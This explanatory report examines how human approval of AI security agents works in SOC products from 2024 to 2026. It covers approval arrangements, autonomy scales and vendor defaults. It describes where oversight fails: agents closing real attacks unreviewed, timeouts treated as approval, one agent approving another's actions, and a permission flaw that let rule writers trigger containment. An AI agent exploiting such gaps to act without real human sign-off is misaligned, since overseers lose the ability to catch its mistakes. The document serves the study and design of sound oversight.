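# Human approval of AI agents' decisions in security operations, 2024 to 2026

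## What a security operations centre does and what an AI agent takes over

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American research non-profit, describes it as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Much of the daily work starts with alerts, which are notices from security tools that something may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless.

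Since 2024, security teams have begun giving part of this work to SOC agents, which are language-model systems that choose their own steps when investigating an alert and return a verdict (malicious or benign), a proposed action, or both. Most vendors and users say that a person still approves the important decisions. The value of that approval depends on what the person is approving. This is easiest to see by following a single alert through a SOC, first without an agent and then with one.

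### One alert, handled by people

An employee's account signs in from London at 10:15 and from New York, 5,500 km away, at 10:45. Nobody can travel that far in half an hour, so either someone else has the password or one of the two locations is misleading. Security teams call this "impossible travel".

Software detects suspicious activity and raises alerts. Sign-in records go to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses logs from across a network. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual computers for abnormal behaviour. Detecting unusual sign-ins usually requires a baseline of normal activity. According to Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, its cloud security product spends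 seven days learning a new user's pattern before it raises any alert about a new location.

The alert then goes to a triage analyst, also called a tier 1 analyst. Microsoft's *Understand SecOps roles* describes this person as the first responder, who quickly handles well-understood patterns and escalates complicated ones. At this stage, the analyst can only close the alert or escalate it. Our analyst looks at the two cities, the internet providers and the devices, and considers innocent explanations. The employee may be using a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Or the employee may have flown to New York, where a phone that had stayed connected to the company's email service reconnected on landing.

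If none of that fits, an investigation analyst, or tier 2 analyst, takes over and looks at everything else the account has done. Microsoft treats a large download of files from the new location as a strong sign of compromise and tells analysts to look for new mailbox rules that forward messages to an outside address. It also suggests asking the employee's manager whether the employee is travelling, since the logs may not show this.

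The analyst then gives a verdict. If it is "malicious", the next step is containment, an action that limits the attack. Here the analyst suspends the account and resets the password. In other cases, containment might mean isolating a computer or blocking an address. During recovery, someone removes whatever the intruder left behind and decides when it is safe to restore the account. A SOC manager oversees the whole process and sets priorities.

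Investigating attacks is slow work. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person SOC of an American supercomputing centre and found that 65% of successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate. The team detected most of these attacks on the day they happened, but the investigations that followed lasted 53 days on average.

SOCs had ways to reduce this work well before language models. One is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), software that runs playbooks, which are response steps written in advance for a given kind of event. A playbook for our alert might check both addresses against a list of company VPNs and suspend the account if neither matches. Containment without a person is therefore not new. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has had a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind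 some alerts.

The other way is to hire a managed detection service, an outside SOC that watches many customers at once. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) point out in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that managed providers have limited visibility into their customers' business processes. This makes alerts like ours harder to judge, because an analyst at a provider can't just ask a colleague at the next desk who is in New York this week.

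### The same alert, handled by an agent

A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop, in which it reads the current state, picks an action such as a log query, runs it, and uses the result to pick the next action.

In a plausible run on the sign-in alert, the agent starts with the hypothesis that someone has stolen the password. The account's sign-in history shows that the New York device is new, but that the connection came through a mobile carrier, which would fit an employee travelling with a new phone. The agent revises its hypothesis and looks for a flight booking or earlier sign-ins on the way to an airport, but finds neither. It then queries the mailbox and finds a rule, created at 10:52, that forwards invoices to an outside address.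 It returns the verdict "malicious", gives these findings as its reasons, and proposes disabling the account.

Real systems are often more rigid than that. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) presents a workflow with three model calls. The first picks from four ready-made queries, may add one of its own, and searches the text logs for keywords. The second summarises the results. The third returns one of four answers: malicious, benign, uncertain, or investigate further. If the answer is to investigate further, the workflow repeats, with a maximum of two rounds in total.

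*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example almost identical to our alert, with sign-ins from London at 10:15 and New York at 10:45. The system makes one query for recent sign-ins, works out the distance and the time, and concludes that the travel was impossible and the alert needs action. It is instructed to consider VPN and mobile explanations, but its reasoning trace gives only distance and time as grounds. The conclusion may well be right, but a person reading the trace could not tell whether the system had ruled out the most common innocent explanation. The system took a median of about two and a half minutes per alert.

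An agent chooses its own next step, while a playbook follows steps fixed beforehand. The playbook therefore runs the same checks every time and can't handle a case that falls outside them. A chat assistant answers the questions an analyst asks, while an agent, according to the security vendor Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, "decides for itself what to ask next". In practice, the boundary between agents and playbooks is blurry. The *CORTEX* workflow for impossible travel runs a fixed query, uses the model only to judge the results, and then applies a fixed rule to the model's answer.

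*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) found that agents free to choose their own steps did significantly better than fixed playbooks written by experts. The tests used simulated companies with hundreds of thousands of logged events, into which the researchers planted attacks from a library of 74 scenarios and harmless decoys, such as travel logins with an unfamiliar country, an unknown device and a foreign address. The agents found 82–88% of the attack's traces, such as addresses and domains, but only 61–72% of the traces they reported belonged to the attack. Roughly a third of the evidence in a typical report was therefore spurious, which matters a good deal if a person relies on the report to approve an action.

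### Two errors and their costs

An agent or an analyst can misjudge the London and New York sign-ins in two ways. They can miss an attack (a false negative), closing the alert as benign while an intruder reads the mail. Or they can judge harmless activity malicious (a false positive) and contain it needlessly, locking out an employee for using a VPN.

The two mistakes do not do equal harm. An employee who is wrongly locked out complains within minutes, and someone can switch the account back on. Nobody complains about a missed attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review, so the intrusion continues. But needless containment can be harmful too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that badly configured automation may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate it, and disrupt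 an organisation's services.

A little arithmetic shows how the two costs trade off. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, M the cost of missing it and C the cost of a needless lockout. Disabling the account is worth it when

p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + M).

If a missed attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless lockout, an agent should lock the account when the probability of an attack is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the account runs a hospital's booking system and a needless lockout would do as much harm as an intrusion, the threshold is 50%. The right threshold therefore depends on the account's role in the business.

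Tsegai and colleagues tested how often agents make the more serious error, missing a real attack. They gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of them attack-related, and had each design search the logs for itself. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. One cause was that agents treated empty searches as if they were evidence that nothing had happened. When searches for surrounding activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks.

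The researchers then built a design in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another demands stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. All the designs in the comparison used the same underlying model, so a SOC agent's accuracy can't be judged without knowing how the agent was designed.

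### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 10,000 sign-ins a day, one of them by an intruder. Its detector flags 99% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of genuine sign-ins. On a typical day it flags the intruder and about 100 genuine sign-ins, so only about 1% of its alerts involve an intruder.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with the same figures for a medical test, then applied it to computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore the base rate, which is how common the event is. If two of 100,000 events a day are intrusions and the detector never misses one, a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events means that two in three alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson wrote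 that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

The supercomputing centre in the study by Yang and colleagues logged between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, and only 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. Successful attacks were even rarer than that figure suggests, because one break-in can set off many alerts (a single compromised database server produced about 1,100). About half of all alerts were "benign triggers", where the detection rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. At least another 27% were attacks that failed. Of the 11 successful attacks in those years, 4 could not be detected from network alerts at all. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network. A bank's numbers would differ, but probably not by enough to make most alerts real.

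Microsoft reports that changes to its impossible-travel detection cut false positives by almost 75%. At the company above, the same cut would reduce the number of employees who trigger false alerts from 100 a day to about 25, so about one alert in 26 would be real. That would be a big improvement for the analysts, but still far too few real alerts to justify disabling accounts on the alert alone in most businesses. Ignoring the alerts would make the detector useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes.

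Investigation helps because it raises or lowers p before anyone acts, but base rates affect the agent's results too. Going by the published rates, the improved design from Tsegai and colleagues wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in their test, so about 95% of its escalations were real attacks. But 18% of the alerts in that test were attack-related. If the same agent received 100,000 alerts in the supercomputing centre's proportions, with ten tied to attacks, and its error rates stayed the same, it would escalate nine or ten of the attack alerts and nearly 1,200 harmless ones. Fewer than one escalation in a hundred would be real. The error rates might well change, because three detection rules produced nearly all the harmless alerts in the test. The agent would still remove almost 99% of the queue, which is why SOCs want it.

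Because attacks are so rare, accuracy is also a poor measure of how well an agent closes alerts. Someone who closed all 100,000 alerts unread would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack. Experiments on analysts don't necessarily reproduce this rarity. In *Cry Wolf* (2020), a set of simulated impossible-travel alerts, 30 of the 73 are true alarms.

SOCs ask a person to approve these decisions. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Human approval is the obvious stopgap. The person might know that the employee is in New York this week, or notice that nobody checked for a VPN. They might also just click "approve" on a confident paragraph that is the four-hundredth they have seen that day. So what does human approval add between the agent's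 verdict and the disabling of the account?

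## What counts as human approval, and what does not

A person's contribution depends on which decision they see and whether they see it before the agent acts. Security products and services offer at least six arrangements that may be counted as human approval. Suppose the agent has judged the London and New York sign-ins malicious, and its next step is to disable the account.

In a verdict review, an analyst checks the agent's judgement before the case closes or moves on. In action approval, the analyst consents to disabling a particular account before it happens. Under a standing authorisation, the SOC agreed months ago to disable any account that meets certain criteria, so the agent goes ahead. A veto window gives people a short time to cancel an action before it runs. In review after the fact, somebody reads a log of what the agent did. If the company has hired an outside SOC, the approver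 may work for the provider.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | If nobody answers | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict review | The verdict and the agent's reasons | The case stays open | They can reopen a closed case, but can't recover what an intruder took meanwhile |
| Action approval | One proposed action and its target | The request waits, lapses or goes ahead, depending on the settings | Everything before approval; afterwards, only what the action allows |
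| Standing authorisation | A class of actions and its conditions, but no individual case | The action runs, since it needs no answer | Permission for future cases, and past actions if reversible |
| Veto window | One action that is about to run | The action runs | Everything until the window closes |
| Review after the fact | A record of completed actions | The action stands | Reversible actions, but not the disruption so far |
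| Approval by a hired provider | The provider's analyst sees the case; the customer may see only a notice | The customer's agreement with the provider settles it | Whatever the action allows |

### Silence and reversal

Security products differ in whether they treat an unanswered request as approval. Under the semi-automatic settings described in Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, as they stood in 2024, a pending action lapsed after seven days and counted as rejected. Rapid7, a managed detection provider, used to treat no response as consent. Customers who connected the chat program Slack could speed up or cancel a containment action before it ran, and if they did neither, it went ahead. In *Response Actions and Active Response 2.0* (2023), Rapid7 announced that it was removing this prompt to reduce "time to action, complexity, and set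 up time". For customers who had used the prompt, the change replaced the chance to veto each action with a standing authorisation.

According to Microsoft's *Visit the Action center to see remediation actions*, analysts can also select several pending actions of the same type and approve them together. An analyst who approves forty actions this way has consented to all of them, but may have considered only one.

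How much a reviewer can repair after the fact depends on the action. Arctic Wolf's *Response action descriptions* lists a reversal for most containment actions, but none for terminating a process. The provider can reconnect an isolated computer, restore a quarantined file and re-enable a disabled account. Reversing an action doesn't undo the disruption it has already caused, such as the hours in which a hospital could take no bookings.

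A person who gives a standing authorisation exercises judgement when setting its conditions. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes a feature that automatically contains accounts and devices unless the customer has excluded them beforehand. Whoever writes the exclusions has to foresee which lockouts would be disastrous, without seeing the alerts.

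Deepwatch, another managed provider, publishes a sample policy for resetting the password of an ordinary employee whose account has a high risk score. An analyst approves the reset during business hours, but it runs autonomously at night and on weekends. If business hours are 40 of the week's 168 hours, approval is required for about a quarter of the week. Deepwatch tells customers that "you always have an expert in the loop", on the grounds that its analysts can intervene at any point. That may be true, but outside business hours no analyst has to approve the reset before it runs.

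Hired security providers let customers choose how much to delegate. Huntress customers can authorise remediation in advance or click to approve it. Microsoft's experts can recommend actions but not carry them out if the customer gives them a "security reader" role, and can carry out agreed actions if they have a "security operator" role.

Sophos' *MDR threat response* sets out three modes. In "Notify Only", Sophos takes no action against the threat. In "Collaborate", it needs the customer's written authorisation to act. In "Authorize", it contains the threat and tells the customer afterwards. The customer gives standing authorisation in this last mode, but if a Sophos analyst decides each case, a person has still judged the action.

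### A scale from L0 to L4

Many discussions compress these arrangements into a ladder of autonomy. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars:

| Level | Autonomy score A | What the system does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | about 0 | Nothing; analysts work by hand | Full control |
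| L1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | In control: people make every operational decision |
| L2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares responses and waits for approval of critical ones | On the loop: people oversee and step in |
| L3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks and raises exceptions | On the loop |
| L4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handles incidents from start to finish | Out of the loop: people audit and set policy |

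The score comes from a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. Trust is T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U), where E is the system's explainability, P its past performance and U its uncertainty, and the weights add up to 1.

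For a task with complexity 0.4 and risk 0.8, with both λ weights set to 0.5, a trust value of 0.2 makes A 0.52. That is L2, so critical actions wait for a person. If trust rises to 0.5, A is 0.70 and the system acts by itself.

The formula has some odd consequences. When trust reaches 1, autonomy is 1 however dangerous the task. With equal weights, an agent that explains itself perfectly and reports no uncertainty gets a trust score of 0.67 even if it has the worst possible record. On the task above, that score gives an autonomy of 0.80, which qualifies the agent for L3. A SOC could avoid this by putting nearly all the weight on past performance, since the weights are free. The formula can also give a meaningless autonomy of −1 when both λ weights are at their permitted maximum of 1, the task is very complex and very risky, and there is no trust.

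Mohsin and colleagues also give no numerical trust threshold, although their abstract mentions "task-specific trust thresholds". They rate the trust for each task as high (blocking a known malicious address), medium (sorting phishing emails with human review) or low (investigating an attack on an unknown flaw). A SOC manager could not use these ratings to decide when an agent should move from L2 to L3.

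A bigger problem for judging approval is that H is a single number. A person who reviews every verdict and a person who approves every containment might both have an H of 0.5, yet they catch different mistakes. The labels make this difference harder to see. L3 is called "Human-in-the-Loop", but at that level the system isolates computers without asking, and analysts review its work periodically or when it flags uncertainty. Even at L2, the system in the example waits for confirmation only before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts.

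### Authority with an owner and an expiry date

Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, starts from the individual action instead. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, August 2026) proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row lists how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who is accountable for it, the "gate" where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action, and the harm that remains possible. The last column gives the events that reopen the decision and the row's expiry date.

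Zeltser's five levels also run from L0 to L4, but the boundary for approval is sharper. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser names them Manual, Advisory, Supervised, Conditional and Independent. At Supervised, a person approves each action before it takes effect. At Conditional, the agent acts within set limits and people handle the exceptions. Zeltser calls the move from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority on the scale.

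Reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting each get their own level, so one agent can have several. An agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox unsupervised but need approval for each deletion. Zeltser's test is whether someone can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. If the agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, it can reasonably handle routine removals without approval.

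For the sign-in alert, a row might let the agent search logs freely but require an analyst's approval to disable an account. The SOC manager would be accountable for the row. It would expire in six months, or be reopened earlier if the agent requested two needless lockouts in a quarter or the vendor changed the underlying model. Zeltser includes model changes because the agent was given its autonomy based on how the old version performed.

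This table is more useful to a SOC than a score, mainly because it forces someone to look again. But the named owner is responsible for a policy and may never see an individual case. The gate column also needs to be filled in carefully, since approving an action and rolling it back are very different safeguards. Zeltser points out that a row is only a policy until software or a manual check enforces it.

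### A human in the loop, and nobody judging

A SOC that requires an analyst's approval for every containment, but lets its agent close any case the agent judges benign, can truthfully say that no account is disabled without human approval. But if the agent mistakes the New York intruder for an employee on a business trip, it closes the case without asking to disable the account, and no human sees it.

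Mohsin and colleagues tested an agent, CyberAlly, with roughly this arrangement in simulated attacks on a port. At L2 it needed approval for major actions. It sent suspicious alerts to analysts and archived those it classified as benign. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, but there is no count of the attacks it archived. That count matters because ordinary agent designs missed at least 40% of attack alerts in tests by Tsegai and colleagues.

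In many businesses, requiring approval for containment also guards against needless lockouts, which do less harm than missed attacks. Suppose an agent asks to disable 100 accounts and is right about 95 of them, and a missed attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless lockout. A perfect reviewer prevents five lockouts. A reviewer who prevents those five but also rejects one request to contain a real attack does twenty times as much harm as good, unless somebody catches the mistake. Finding a single attack among the closed alerts would do as much good as preventing a hundred needless lockouts. A SOC that can spare only one reviewer may therefore do better to have them sample closed alerts, except where a lockout is itself a disaster, as with the hospital's booking system.

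An approval step with a timeout can pass without anyone approving it. In one example in Palo Alto Networks' *Create a Communication Task*, the software sends people a question every hour for six hours, and if nobody replies, the playbook proceeds as though the answer were "Yes". The example is a generic survey, but a SOC could use the same kind of question to seek approval for a containment action. According to the company's *Playbook Task Fields*, whoever builds the playbook can choose either "yes" or "no" as the automatic answer.

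Proceeding without an answer may be the right choice when an attack is spreading and everyone is asleep. The approval step is then a veto window with a six-hour limit, and the SOC should call it that. The effect of a default "yes" also depends on the question. It locks the employee out if the question is "Disable this account?" but lets an intruder continue if the question is "Is this sign-in legitimate?" Sophos has a better fallback. Customers in "Collaborate" mode can allow Sophos to act if it has phoned every listed contact and none has acknowledged, which passes the decision to another team instead of assuming an answer.

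Approval by a second agent is not human approval, though it might well improve the result. The best design in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues had one agent challenge another's verdict, and it missed far fewer attacks. Mohsin and colleagues expect future SOCs to use teams of agents under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. Suppose such an orchestrator approves the lockout and a person signs the incident report that evening. Two pieces of software have still decided whether to disable the account. If both run on the same model and search the same incomplete logs, they may also make the same mistake. A second agent is a quality control that a SOC can judge by its error rate, but it can't supply what a SOC wants from a person, such as the knowledge that the employee is in New York.

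The last case does not involve a language model. NIST's *CVE-2026-72665 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a missing permission check in Kibana, the web interface where users of Elastic's security software write detection rules. These rules set the conditions that raise an alert, and they can also trigger a response on the affected computer. Because of the flaw, someone allowed to write and evaluate detection rules could cause responses on managed computers without the privileges those responses normally require. Depending on the response, this could disclose information from those computers or change their state.

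The flaw affected every version from 8.5.0 to 8.19.19 and from 9.0.0 to 9.4.4. Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-96)* (2026) rates its severity 8.1 out of 10 and offers no remedy other than upgrading. MITRE's *CVE-2026-72665* (2026) gives the same version ranges and a publication date of 13 August. These records don't show that anyone exploited the flaw, and Elastic identified no specific signs of compromise.

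Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-95)* (2026) covers a closely related gap that let people with only rule-writing privileges attach responses such as isolating a computer. Earlier that year, Elastic's security update ESA-2026-19 dealt with another missing check on who could configure isolation and process termination.

A rule that triggers containment is a standing authorisation, and it counts as approval only if its author has the authority to give it. In each of these cases a human wrote the rule and so was involved in everything it did, but an engineer with no right to isolate a computer could arrange for software to do it without the agreement of anyone who had that right. An agent working through such an engineer's account could presumably have done the same. A SOC could have had a sound row in Zeltser's matrix without knowing that its software failed to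 enforce it.

### When approval is a check

Human approval is a check only if the reviewer would probably have answered differently had the agent been wrong. A reviewer who rejects one request in twenty at random may look attentive in the statistics but provides no check. The agent's decision therefore has to reach a person before it takes effect, and that person needs evidence, competence, time and real freedom to refuse.

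Evidence means the facts behind the verdict, including what the agent looked for and didn't find. If the agent confidently writes only "impossible travel, account compromised", the reviewer has no basis for disagreeing. If it also reports the forwarding rule created at 10:52 and the mobile carrier behind the New York connection, the reviewer can weigh one against the other.

Judging a case takes both security expertise and knowledge of the employee's circumstances, and often no one person has both. An analyst at a hired provider knows what a forwarding rule usually means, while the employee's manager knows about the employee's trip. Either could click "approve" without being able to judge the case alone. The SOC also has to know who is answering. Palo Alto Networks' playbooks can email people questions, but requiring them to log in before answering is optional. If the question goes to the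 employee's own mailbox, an intruder with access to that mailbox may be the one who answers.

Whether an analyst has time to check each request depends partly on how many there are. An analyst who gets 60 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the analyst can check 32 of them, and the rest will wait, time out or be approved unread. A seven-day deadline doesn't help if requests arrive faster than analysts can check them.

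A reviewer is free to refuse only if a "no" stops the action and doesn't get the reviewer into trouble. An analyst who blocks a correct lockout may have to explain a breach, while one who approves a wrong lockout can point to the agent's recommendation. Unless the SOC's managers treat reasonable refusals as part of the job, approving is safer for the analyst regardless of the evidence. Reviewers also need a way to say they can't tell. One of Palo Alto Networks' examples offers three replies, "Yes", "No" and "Not sure", but the playbook has conditions only for the first two.

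## Where vendors put the human decision in their products

Security vendors set many of these conditions through their products' defaults. These determine which actions a product takes by itself, which it only suggests, and what it shows the person who has to respond.

In the main products, agents that investigate alerts can close harmless ones without human approval but stop short of containment. Containment without approval comes from older detectors built for particular kinds of attack, and Microsoft turns it on by default. One exception is the managed provider Blackpoint Cyber, which since July 2026 has offered an agent that locks accounts without approval.

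| Product and release | What it reads | What it closes alone | What it executes alone | Default, and who can change it | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft automatic attack disruption (2022) | Signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud apps | Nothing; people investigate | Isolates computers, disables accounts, blocks addresses | On; a Security Administrator can exclude assets, but a full opt-out goes through Microsoft's support desk | A banner and a list of actions already taken |
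| Microsoft Copilot Guided Response (April 2024) | Alerts, past incidents and analysts' past decisions | Nothing | Nothing | Makes suggestions, which analysts can ignore | A suggested verdict, suggested actions and similar past incidents |
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent (March 2025, at first only for phishing) | Alerts and, for email alerts, the messages themselves | Alerts it judges false | No containment | Off until a Security Administrator sets it up | The verdict, the main evidence and a diagram of the agent's steps |
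| Microsoft Attack Investigation Agent (in Microsoft Perception, general release November 2026) | Computers, accounts, email and cloud resources, including activity that raised no alert | Works on threats that triage has already confirmed | Recommends containment | A person or an automatic trigger starts it | A timeline of the attack, what the intruder compromised and a ranked response |
| Blackpoint AI SOC Agent (July 2026) | Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts | Filters out noise | Suspends accounts, resets passwords, ends sessions | Part of every tier of the identity service; Blackpoint's SOC set its limits | The agent's full reasoning, for cases that go to a Blackpoint analyst |

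### Suggesting verdicts and closing alerts

Copilot Guided Response is the most cautious of the five. It offers an analyst a verdict, a containment action, and up to five similar past incidents, according to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024). It uses random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, rather than a language model, and it isn't a SOC agent. Microsoft retrains the forests every week on the decisions of customers' own analysts.

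In Microsoft's internal tests, the model that suggests actions reached 99% precision and 62% recall. Nearly every action it suggested matched the one on record, but it missed 38% of the actions that analysts had taken. Precision here measures agreement with analysts, so if a company's analysts disable accounts too readily, the model learns to recommend that and still scores well. Customers rated 89% of their interactions with the product positively.

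Freitas and Gharib also explain that the product stops at suggestions because a fully automated system would need very high confidence, such as 99%, to avoid disabling something critical. They consider that often impractical, which is a little surprising given that their own model had reached 99% precision. This may be because precision is an average, so a model can be right 99% of the time overall but much less often on unusual accounts, such as administrators', where a mistake does the most damage.

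Microsoft's triage agent has more authority. Microsoft introduced it in March 2025 for emails that employees report as phishing, and extended it to some identity and cloud alerts at the RSA Conference in 2026. It starts automatically when a supported alert arrives. According to Microsoft, the agent resolves an alert if it classifies it as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious.

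The agent can therefore dismiss a real attack, usually the more harmful mistake, without anyone's approval. An analyst can filter the incident list for the agent's work and reopen a case, but this flow doesn't require it.

As of May 2026, the agent handled three kinds of identity alert: password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), an account compromised after such an attack, and a suspicious inbox rule. It did not handle impossible travel, so the London and New York alert in our example would still have gone to a person. But the rule created at 10:52, which forwards invoices to an outside address, could have triggered a separate alert. If the agent decided that the employee was just sending invoices to an accountant, it would close that alert, and the analyst working on the sign-ins might then find the best evidence of an intrusion already marked "False Positive".

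The agent's limits are at least partly technical. With its recommended permissions, it can read security data, manage alerts and, for email alerts, read the messages, but it can't disable an account. A Security Administrator sets it up, chooses the kinds of alert it handles, and can pause or remove it. The administrator can also connect it to an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions. Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with minimal permissions, and a SOC that ignores this advice loses much of the protection.

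For each alert, the analyst gets a card with the verdict and the main incriminating evidence, and can open a second view showing the steps that led to the verdict. This is much better than "account compromised" with no explanation. But the card shows only the case for the verdict, so the analyst has to open the second view to learn what the agent checked.

Analysts can also correct the agent. If an analyst changes a verdict, the correction goes into an audit record and doesn't affect later alerts unless the analyst chooses to "teach" the agent, which Microsoft allows only for email alerts. The agent then turns the analyst's explanation into a lesson and uses it as evidence when similar emails arrive. Before the analyst saves a lesson, the software shows a preview and checks for conflicts with earlier feedback. A Security Administrator can reject the lesson later. These precautions are sensible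 because a lesson works much like a standing authorisation. If an analyst wrongly teaches the agent that invoices from a certain sender are harmless, the lesson influences every future verdict on that sender.

The share of alerts that pass through this process has grown quickly. Microsoft (2026) put it at about 80% of a typical queue in its Defender security product when it announced the general release of Perception, its platform for teams of security agents, in November 2026. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are real attacks. If the agent takes a representative 800 and makes no mistakes, it closes 792, and people see the 8 attacks it confirms plus the 200 alerts it doesn't cover. The 80% is Microsoft's own figure and measures coverage, so a buyer still needs to know how many attacks are among the alerts the agent closes.

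Another agent in Perception takes over the confirmed threats. It reconstructs the attack and recommends a response, such as containing an account or isolating a computer. Microsoft says that, overall, security teams "approve critical actions". A customer would want to know which actions count as critical before relying on that approval. Closing an alert does not seem to be one of them, judging by the existing triage rules.

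### Containment that is on by default

The attack disruption feature is older than any of these agents. Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR’s automatic attack disruption* dates its introduction to 2022. In the presentation *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption*, Microsoft researcher Partyka (2024) lists it as enabled by default. It targets attacks such as ransomware run by human intruders, financial fraud from a hijacked mailbox, and stolen sign-in sessions.

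Microsoft describes the process in three stages. The software combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud apps into a single incident, identifies which accounts and devices the attacker controls, and then contains them. It uses models including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The software is closer to a large set of specialised detectors than to an agent that plans its own investigation.

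The actions vary in severity. The software can disable an account, or it can "contain" a user, which blocks the account's connections to protected computers but leaves the account active in the company's directory. It can also isolate a computer for a limited time, a feature still in preview. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can release assets from a central list of actions once they have finished investigating.

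Microsoft's settings are confusing for a customer who wants to approve these actions first. Microsoft offers several automation levels for groups of devices. The strictest form of approval, "Semi - require approval for all folders", requires approval for all remediation actions, but Microsoft states elsewhere that the "Semi" level allows attack disruption to run without manual approval. A SOC manager who chose this setting could still find that the software had isolated a computer without approval.

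Microsoft's attack disruption has no documented setting that requires human approval before it acts. The manager can let it act, or exclude particular accounts, addresses and groups of devices. Excluding a group of devices means choosing "No automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for that group. To opt out completely, the customer must open a support case and briefly explain the decision. The customer then still gets the alerts but no automatic containment. Microsoft advises against both exclusions and opting out, saying they weaken protection. The extra steps probably keep most customers on the default.

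Microsoft's justification is accuracy. It reports at least 99% confidence in its containment actions, where confidence means precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. Microsoft calculates this figure from its own production data, and its own experts help classify which detections were right. It runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them in stages.

If the 99% figure is correct, the formula for weighing the two errors favors disabling the account unless a needless lockout does more than 99 times as much harm as a missed attack. It would favor acting even for the hospital's booking system. But the formula only compares acting with doing nothing. A staffed SOC can also ask an analyst, who might prevent some needless lockouts but would delay the response. The 99% is also, again, an average, and the rate may differ at a hospital with unusual systems.

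Other software can also undo containment without anyone deciding to. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that, during an attack, such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled. The intruder would then be back in the mailbox, while the SOC still had a record of a successful containment.

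Microsoft is extending the same approach to software flaws. Its *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of "vulnerability shielding", which protects systems with a known flaw until the customer installs a permanent fix. The feature is on by default and applies its controls autonomously during an attack. It is supposed to choose the narrowest protection that works, which should limit disruption if the software is wrong.

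Other products leave more of the decision to whoever configures them. Darktrace, a British vendor, lets customers choose whether a person confirms each automatic response or the software acts alone. SentinelOne's endpoint software offers a similar choice between only reporting a threat and also acting on it. Google's alert triage agent, announced in April 2025, is closer to Microsoft's in that it investigates an alert and returns a verdict with its evidence.

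CrowdStrike (2025) puts the human decision even earlier. One of the agents in its Charlotte AI product turns a plain-language description into an automated workflow, without coding. If an engineer asks for a workflow that isolates any computer showing signs of ransomware, the engineer approves it once, when it goes live, and that approval covers every later isolation. The engineer also has to check that the generated steps match the request, which is harder for someone who chose the tool because they don't write code. CrowdStrike's slogan that its agents work with "the judgment of elite analysts" does not replace that check.

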